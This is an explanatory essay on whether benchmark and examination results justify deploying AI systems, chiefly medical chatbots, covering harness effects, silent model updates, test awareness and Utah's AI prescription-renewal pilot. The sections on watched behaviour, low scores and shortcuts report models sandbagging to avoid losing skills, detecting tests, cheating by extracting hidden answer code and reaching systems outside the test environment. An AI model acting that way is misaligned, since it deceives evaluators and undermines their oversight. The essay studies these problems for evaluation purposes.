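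GPT-4o's score on these questions rose from 36.7% to 41.7%, but was still ten points below GPT-5's score on the changed version. A weak model's score can't fall far, so a small drop counts in a model's favor only if its score on the changed questions is also good.

Culleton and Chang (2026), in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, tried a similar approach in statics, the branch of mechanics that deals with forces on objects at rest. They had ChatGPT write 25 questions that it could solve. ChatGPT-5 scored 100% on these in text, 68% when the researchers redrew them as diagrams, and 60% when they also changed the numbers in the diagrams. The larger drop came with the switch to diagrams, which also tested whether the model could read a drawing. The last two scores differ by only two questions, and on problems with several steps ChatGPT-5 did better with the new numbers. Culleton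 and Chang accept that 25 questions may be too few to generalise from.

### Newer and stronger models

Reasoning models appear more robust than earlier models. Their scores fell least in the "none of the other answers" experiment, and the two models that passed every software-testing examination kept more than 90% of their correct answers under all six changes combined. In arithmetic, adding clearly irrelevant clauses barely lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score. These results come from different subjects with different changes, so they do not measure a rate of improvement.

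Image questions are an exception, at least for the models of 2025. Longer clinical cases can also still lead strong models into errors. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on medical cases rewritten to add stresses such as contradictory information or emotional language. All four were about equally good at recognising which cases were urgent, and the rewriting reversed only about 5% of those judgements. But in five of 40 cases with contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement while the other three stayed right, so models of that generation could get those five cases right.

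A small drop in score is reassuring only about the changes the researchers tried, and it is less reassuring if the developer trained the model on similar changes.

### From a drop to a rehearsed answer

A drop can combine rehearsal with added difficulty. Let k be the share of the original questions that a model answers from knowledge, and r the share it answers correctly only through rehearsal. Suppose the change defeats every rehearsed answer, and also makes the model lose a fraction d of the answers it knows. Leaving guesses aside:

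original score = k + r

changed score = k·(1 − d)

drop = r + k·d

One of the models tested by Bedi and colleagues scored 85.3% on the original questions and 48.5% on the changed ones. If the change added no difficulty, rehearsal accounts for the whole drop of 36.8 points. If the change made the model miss a fifth of the questions it knew how to answer, rehearsal accounts for about 25 points. If it made the model miss 43% of them, rehearsal accounts for none of the drop. All three cases produce the same two scores, so a researcher needs some other way to find how much difficulty the change added.

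One way to check whether the changed questions are simply harder is to give both versions to people who have never practised the originals. If medical students lose five points where a model loses 37, added difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the scores of a schoolchild who understood the arithmetic would not vary as much as their models' scores did, but they did not report testing any schoolchildren. The GSM1k study came closer to a proper control by checking that people solved about as many old problems as new ones in the same time. A human control group can still mislead, because some changes, such as adding a diagram, may be harder for models than for people for reasons unrelated to prior practice.

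A researcher can avoid that problem by writing new questions of the same difficulty as the public ones and altering both sets in the same way. No model can have rehearsed the new questions, so the drop in a model's score when they are altered measures how much harder the alterations make them for that model. If altering the questions lowers the model's score by 37 points on the public set and 30 on the new set, rehearsal explains about seven points of the larger drop.

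For some decisions, it doesn't matter why a model's score drops when the questions are changed. Children's weights vary, so if changing the weight in dose questions lowers the score, the lower score better indicates how the model will perform in practice. Clinical work doesn't involve choosing an option marked "none of the other answers", so a drop on questions with that option matters only if it reveals something about how the model answers ordinary ones.

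The wrong answers can provide the most direct evidence. When the boy in the paracetamol question weighs 24 kg, a candidate who slips in the arithmetic might choose any of the four wrong options, but one repeating a practised answer will choose 12.5 ml. Suppose a model makes 20 errors on changed questions like this, and 12 of them match the original answer. If each wrong option were equally likely, only five would match on average, and 12 or more would match about one time in a thousand. The old answer may be tempting for other reasons, such as being close to the new one, so the researcher should also count how often people who never saw the original question choose it.

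## Whether the system deployed is the system examined

The fifth premise of the argument for deployment is that the system deployed is, and behaves as, the system examined. The product in use must therefore have the same version and configuration as the examined system, and it must behave the same way when nobody is testing it. Researchers who alter examination questions keep the system fixed, but after a real examination a developer or customer tends to change the system that passed.

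### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the aim by experimenting. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record of the game when it grows too long.

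| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

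OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two memory features it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but it is right that a test with settings no customer uses reveals little about the product.

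ARC Prize kept the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general system should manage without special help. A harness can even contain the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had built by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score was due to the people who wrote the harness. OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, contain no knowledge of particular games.

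A certificate should name the harness that the product will use. A company that deploys Astra with OpenAI's memory features can rely on the 99.9% score, while a buyer comparing Astra with a rival needs the 62.7% score. A hospital that connects Astra to its own software needs a third score, which nobody has measured. If the pass mark were 80%, Astra would pass in one harness and fail in the other, so a certificate that named only "GPT-6 Astra" would leave out the harness, which decided the result.

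TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that widely shared reports, including TNW's own, left out the harness when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### How much the harness usually matters

Memory matters unusually much in a game whose rules the player must discover, so the gap may be smaller in other work. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five openly available models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient histories. They split each average score into parts:

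score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between runs

The interaction between model and harness measures whether a harness suits some models better than others. Suppose model A scores 80% in one harness and 60% in another, and model B does the reverse. Both models average 70%, and so do both harnesses, so the model and harness effects are zero. But a hospital that uses either harness would see a 20-point difference between the models.

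In the medical tasks, the harness effect and the interaction together explained about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best throughout. Google's Gemma 4 answered 49% of the questions about long patient histories correctly in one harness and 77% in another. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the model produced an answer at all than in how good its answers were.

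*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four in a harness that added a reviewer, with 93.6% of cases handled correctly, and the least compliant when it had to find the rules by searching, with 82.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash scored about the same in every harness. Models ranked next to each other have overlapping margins of error, so the rankings are uncertain.

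Other studies suggest that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared results across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that a score change should be credited to a new harness only if it is larger than the change from simply rerunning the test. It found real effects on pass rates only in particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the effect depended on the model.

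However, an examiner certifies one pairing of model and harness, and the harness's effect on that pairing can still be large when the average effect is small. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own.

A model's score can also depend on how the questions reach it. Most published scores come from an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model, whereas most people use a website or an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between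 GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API. The companies do not reveal exactly which model answers on the website, so some of the comparisons may have been between different versions. Either way, an examiner who tests a chatbot through the API could pass a product that would have narrowly failed on the website.

### When the model behind a product changes

Many products rely on a model that another company runs and updates, so a product may change even when its maker has altered nothing. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) describes an early example, in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51%, about the level of guessing, in the June version.

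*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour in a set of test conversations changed between August and October 2025, though the API name stayed the same. In August, it showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. The August figures came from the benchmark's original results, so a difference in procedure might have contributed, but ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same.

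Some changes to a deployed system may last only days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports asking Claude Sonnet 5 every day when its knowledge ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer, and it gave proposed reforms lower scores. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but the three changes coincided, which suggests that Anthropic's service was running a different model or configuration on those days.

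In *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, Wiese (2026) put the same 240 prompts to three unnamed services every week for ten weeks. One service stayed stable, one improved and one got worse midway. Wiese could not determine the causes.

Developers also retire old models openly, and products must then move to a successor. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured how such moves affect individual answers by putting 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. A question counted as changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the problems. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' answers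 often varied, so an easier examination would probably show fewer changes.

The score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marker ignored small formatting errors. A person might not notice such errors, but they might prevent a hospital's software from reading the reply.

Total scores on medical examinations have changed less. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, gave successive models the 600 written questions of China's 2024 medical licensing examination. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% and its successor V3.2 scored 91.0%, while ChatGPT-4o scored 87.2% and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 89.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, and all four models were far above the pass mark of 60%. But the two DeepSeek models missed 48 and 54 questions, and the totals do not show how many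 questions both missed, which matters to a doctor who has learned where the old version goes wrong.

### Which changes should void a certificate

*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that popular harnesses release more than two updates a day, so few certificates would last a day if every change voided them. The FDA's idea of re-testing after significant changes therefore needs a definition of "significant".

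New weights clearly make a different system, including those that result when a customer trains the model further on its own data. A change of setting can also matter. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He then tested whether the model sought extra resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. With reasoning on, it did no worse than a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights did steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

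Kaplan induced this damage on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary updates cause it. But it shows that a hospital that turns off reasoning to save money may be using a system nobody has examined. A cautious rule would void the certificate whenever the weights, reasoning setting, tools or standing instructions change. Smaller changes to the harness could get a short check first.

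Examiners can avoid much of this by tying the certificate to one version of the model. Anyone can keep a copy of an openly released model, but *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that such a model may behave differently from one hosting company to another. The certificate should therefore also name the host. With a closed model, the certificate lasts only until the developer retires that version. A fixed version also misses later corrections, and its medical knowledge goes out of date.

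Requiring developers to announce updates costs less, but an announcement does not show what an update will do, and the product's maker has to trust the developer to make one. A few daily check questions, like those put to Claude Sonnet 5, could catch some unannounced changes.

Re-examining the system after an update measures the update's effect directly. The new version should meet the original thresholds, because an examiner who relaxed them a little for each update could end up approving a much worse product. The examiner should also check that the new version still gets right what the old version did, since the average score can rise even when performance on some items gets worse.

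Re-examining a product after an update takes many questions. If the update lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%, an examiner needs about 680 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, but each reuse is another chance for the questions to leak. If the examination is repeated monthly with the same 5% risk each time, an unchanged product has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

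Evaluators may have even less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often considered necessary.

### Behaviour that depends on being watched

A learner may drive carefully for the examiner and speed the next day. Her licence still correctly records what she can do, and the public relies on police, cameras and insurers to influence what she does. A certificate for a medical chatbot has to cover both ability and behaviour. The chatbot must be able to recognise a heart attack, and it must send the patient to hospital even when nobody is marking the reply. A model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, although detecting the test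 cannot give it knowledge it lacks.

Models can often recognise a test when asked. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model to identify a test does not reveal whether it noticed the test while taking it.

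Models seldom raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and collected three replies to each. A judge model flagged some sign of awareness in 0.17% to 6.1% of each model's replies, and most of the signs were weak or ambiguous. It flagged strategic adaptation to the test in at most 0.2% of replies. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as a test in under 5% of cases in every condition.

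A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and her co-authors found patterns of internal activity in all six models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations. The strength of the pattern on a given prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test. The pattern does not prove recognition, because it may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and casual chats.

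Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 5% of ordinary conversations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 6% of test conversations, the examiner will measure an unsafe rate of 4.7%, close to the true rate. If it recognises 80% of them, the examiner will measure 1%. Because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, the rate at which models mention tests cannot show how far a result is off.

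Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted test awareness inside several models. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Recognising a test could therefore make some models look worse in it than they are in use.

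An examiner who cannot rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test can decline to give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

### Deliberately low scores

A model might hold back in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score brings restrictions. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, produced this behaviour in an artificial setting in 2024 by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test after it had read documents about the consequences of its score. The model scored about 99% when a high score would lead to its deployment, and about 34% when a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove its arithmetic skills. The experiment shows that a model can hold back when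 given a reason, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who exaggerate memory loss to win compensation. They can use a multiple-choice test. If it has 100 questions with five options each, someone who remembers nothing should still score about 20% by guessing, and would get ten or fewer right only about 0.6% of the time. A person who scores that low probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. The same score from a model would be strong evidence that it was deliberately underperforming, but a score of 20% would not show whether the model lacked the knowledge.

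### Shortcuts and the scoring of cheating

A model may also gain marks without doing the task as the examiner intended. In June 2026, this left METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, unable to say how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

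| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes rewards the model for finding faults in the test. METR usually counts them as failures, which suits a certificate best, since an employer who orders a working program does not want one that merely passes the checks. But this may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut.

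METR believes that the harness's instructions and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A measured cheating rate, like a score, therefore applies to the particular configuration tested.

In July 2026, AI agents being tested also reached computer systems outside the test environment. Such conduct need not come from a hidden long-term plan. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for any very long-term goal.

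METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse misconduct. METR might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks the usual tests before deployment cannot settle whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

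## From the examination to practice

The sixth premise of the argument for deployment is that success in an examination carries over to practice. A medical chatbot could pass a fair examination on new questions and still fail to help patients, because patients leave out an important symptom or ignore the reply. Researchers can check this premise for doctors against decades of records. For AI systems, they have a few trials and, since January 2026, a pilot in Utah in which software proposes prescription renewals and doctors check its work.

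### What doctors' scores predict

Norcini and colleagues (2014) linked the Step 2 Clinical Knowledge scores of foreign-trained doctors to 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. Each extra point was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate, after adjustment for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals. A score 20 points higher, about one standard deviation, was therefore associated with a death rate about 4% lower.

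A larger study by Gray and colleagues (2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and about 455,000 stays by older patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification examination were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. If 35 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die within the week, that is about three fewer deaths per 1,000. The study found no significant link between deaths and the overall ratings given at the end of residency by supervisors who had watched the doctors work. The written examination predicted patients' survival better than these ratings did, perhaps because supervisors are reluctant to give low marks.

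Performance tests add information about how doctors communicate. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a clinical skills examination with actors as patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication received 38% more complaints that the regulator considered valid.

All these figures are correlations. High scorers may find jobs in better hospitals or treat healthier patients, and statistical adjustment accounts only for differences that were recorded. The studies also exclude people who failed and never qualified, so they show that higher scores are associated with better care among licensed doctors, but not how much harm the pass mark prevents.

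For AI there is a further difficulty, which would remain even if the adjustments were perfect. Let s be a doctor's score and q some quality the examination does not test, such as care in listening to patients. Suppose patients' results depend on both:

result = b·s + c·q

If q tends to rise by d for every point of s among doctors, a study that records only the score will find that each point improves results by b + c·d. The second term is real for doctors, since careful students often become careful doctors. But a model might gain the same points through more training on text without getting any better at listening, in which case d is zero and each point improves results by only b. The studies of doctors measure the sum, so they can't be used to determine b. An 8% difference in deaths between doctors therefore gives no estimate of the difference between two chatbots with the same scores as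 those doctors.

### Learner drivers

Graduated driver licensing offers evidence about certifying in stages. A new driver first drives with an adult in the car, then alone but with limits on night driving and teenage passengers, and later without restrictions. A 2011 Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling found fewer crashes among young drivers under every such scheme that researchers had evaluated. Among 16-year-olds, the crash rate fell by a median of about 15% in the first year.

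Some of that reduction comes from 16-year-olds driving less, because they are not allowed to drive at night. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) also found that the benefit did not last. American states with strong schemes had 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers than states with none, but 12% more among 18-year-olds, and no clear difference across ages 16 to 19. Some teenagers may have waited to start driving until they were 18, when the restrictions no longer applied in most states, and so started with less practice.

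Performance in the supervised stage is a poor guide to performance afterward. Gershon and colleagues (2018) put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers. The teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses was eight times higher in their first three months of driving alone than in their last three months with an adult beside them. The adults had presumably prevented mistakes or discouraged the teenagers from taking risks. An examiner who looked only at the supervised record would have concluded that these drivers were much safer than they were on their own.

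### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the premise for language models in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them written scenarios, ten in all, in which the participant imagines having certain symptoms. Doctors had agreed in advance on how urgently each case needed care, on a five-step scale from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance, and on which conditions to consider. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

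| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. They were less likely to name a relevant condition, which nearly half of the control group did.

Communication failed in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models suggested a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers about a third of the time, so about half of the good suggestions were left out. The models typically mentioned two or more possibilities, most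 of them wrong, and users had no good way to choose among them. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Medical examination questions would not have revealed the problem. When the team tested the models on MedQA benchmark questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, in some cases a model answered over 80% correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it reached the right answer. Users simulated by another language model did better than real people and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to the human participants' results. This matters for *KlinikeBench* and other examinations that use a model as the patient, because a simulated patient who reports every symptom when asked removes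 one of the main sources of failure.

The trial also has limits. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache knows more about it than a paragraph can convey and has more reason to read the reply carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. When tested alone, the models also chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, so they failed on that measure even without the public involved. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a knowledge score does not establish that the knowledge carries over to practice, but weak evidence about how badly people would do with a product on sale in late 2026.

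### Better results with doctors

Doctors do not automatically diagnose better when they can use a model. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when a doctor had to decide how to use it.

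Training may help doctors use AI. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors 20 hours of instruction in working with AI. Those then given access to GPT-4o scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources.

The best evidence from a working clinic comes from Nairobi, where Korom and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, studied a tool that checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to likely mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. The tool's makers had an interest in the result, but its design avoids two of the failures in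 the British trial, because nobody has to type a good question and a clinician reads the answer.

The same kind of model helped in Nairobi but gave the British public no advantage over a search engine. Whether a product's exam performance carries over to practice depends on its users and on how it fits into their work, so an examiner has to watch people use it to find out. The FDA's clinical confirmation stage would include some of this observation before a product goes on sale, and Utah is trying it with real patients.

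### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, uses AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. Normally only a licensed practitioner may authorise a renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules temporarily so the state can study what happens. It suspended them for Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

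A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or prescription label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It either proposes a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 drugs it may renew include treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

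The pilot works as a staged examination in which the candidate earns freedom from its supervisors. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite the word "draft", sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by licensed doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
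| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Press accounts differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement counts patients, not renewals by class.

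The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures. The state has said the software must show "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves the office to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

Doctronic's application for the pilot cited an earlier study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care usually involves a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-standing treatment is still right, so the 99.2% figure gave the state little basis for predicting how often doctors would accept the AI's renewals.

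### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

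Overall, the doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). If every overly cautious escalation was a request that the doctor would have renewed, the doctors favoured renewal in about 74% of cases. A program that always proposed renewal, without asking the patient anything, would then have agreed with them just as often. The AI's agreement rate was 11 points higher than that, which is less impressive than 91% sounds.

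A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had accepted. But the second doctor usually disagreed with the first, which shows that doctors differ over how much information a renewal requires. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, similarly notes that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

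The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. In a residency, supervisors work for the hospital, not the resident, and have little to gain if a weak resident advances. Doctronic's doctors may have been honest, but their employer needs high agreement to move to phase two. The state has since begun an independent review.

The sample was also small. Phase one covers 250 patients, and the pilot was still in that phase after seven months. If there had been 250 requests by May, the AI would have proposed about 180 renewals, and the 91% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The actual number of requests may have been lower.

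After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with the doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

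Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that it knows where the AI was too cautious. That may well help patients waiting for a safe drug. But it would also change the system that the doctors had been checking, so the 91% would no longer describe the version in use, and a less cautious version might wrongly renew some prescriptions that the old one escalated.

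### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its main clinical argument was that each prescription renewal is a medical decision, because doses need adjusting and side effects or interactions can appear. A patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

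The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal and that the AI asks about the things the board had listed. It added that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The letter noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the request. The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

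The reply answers the objection for phase one but not for phase three, when nobody will read most of the decisions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to this shift from continuous to occasional review. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) takes the clinical argument more seriously than the letter did. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but it does not reliably show a recent decline in kidney function, a pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office concedes that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It also argues that ordinary care often falls short of the board's ideal, since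 covering doctors approve queues of renewal requests with little individual review and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

The comparison with ordinary care is fair, but the office admits it is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and can at least talk to her. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free telehealth visit, without requiring either. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding checks for several others. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for instance, would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days.

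The memo also identified a problem with accountability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewal decisions. A supervised trainee works under someone who is responsible for the trainee's mistakes, but these terms would have left patients unsure whether anyone was responsible for the system's.

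### The position since October 2026

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic health. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that August AI's pilot draws on the experience with Doctronic and adds outside evaluators, better access to health records, firmer accountability for the company and a formula for ranking drugs by risk.

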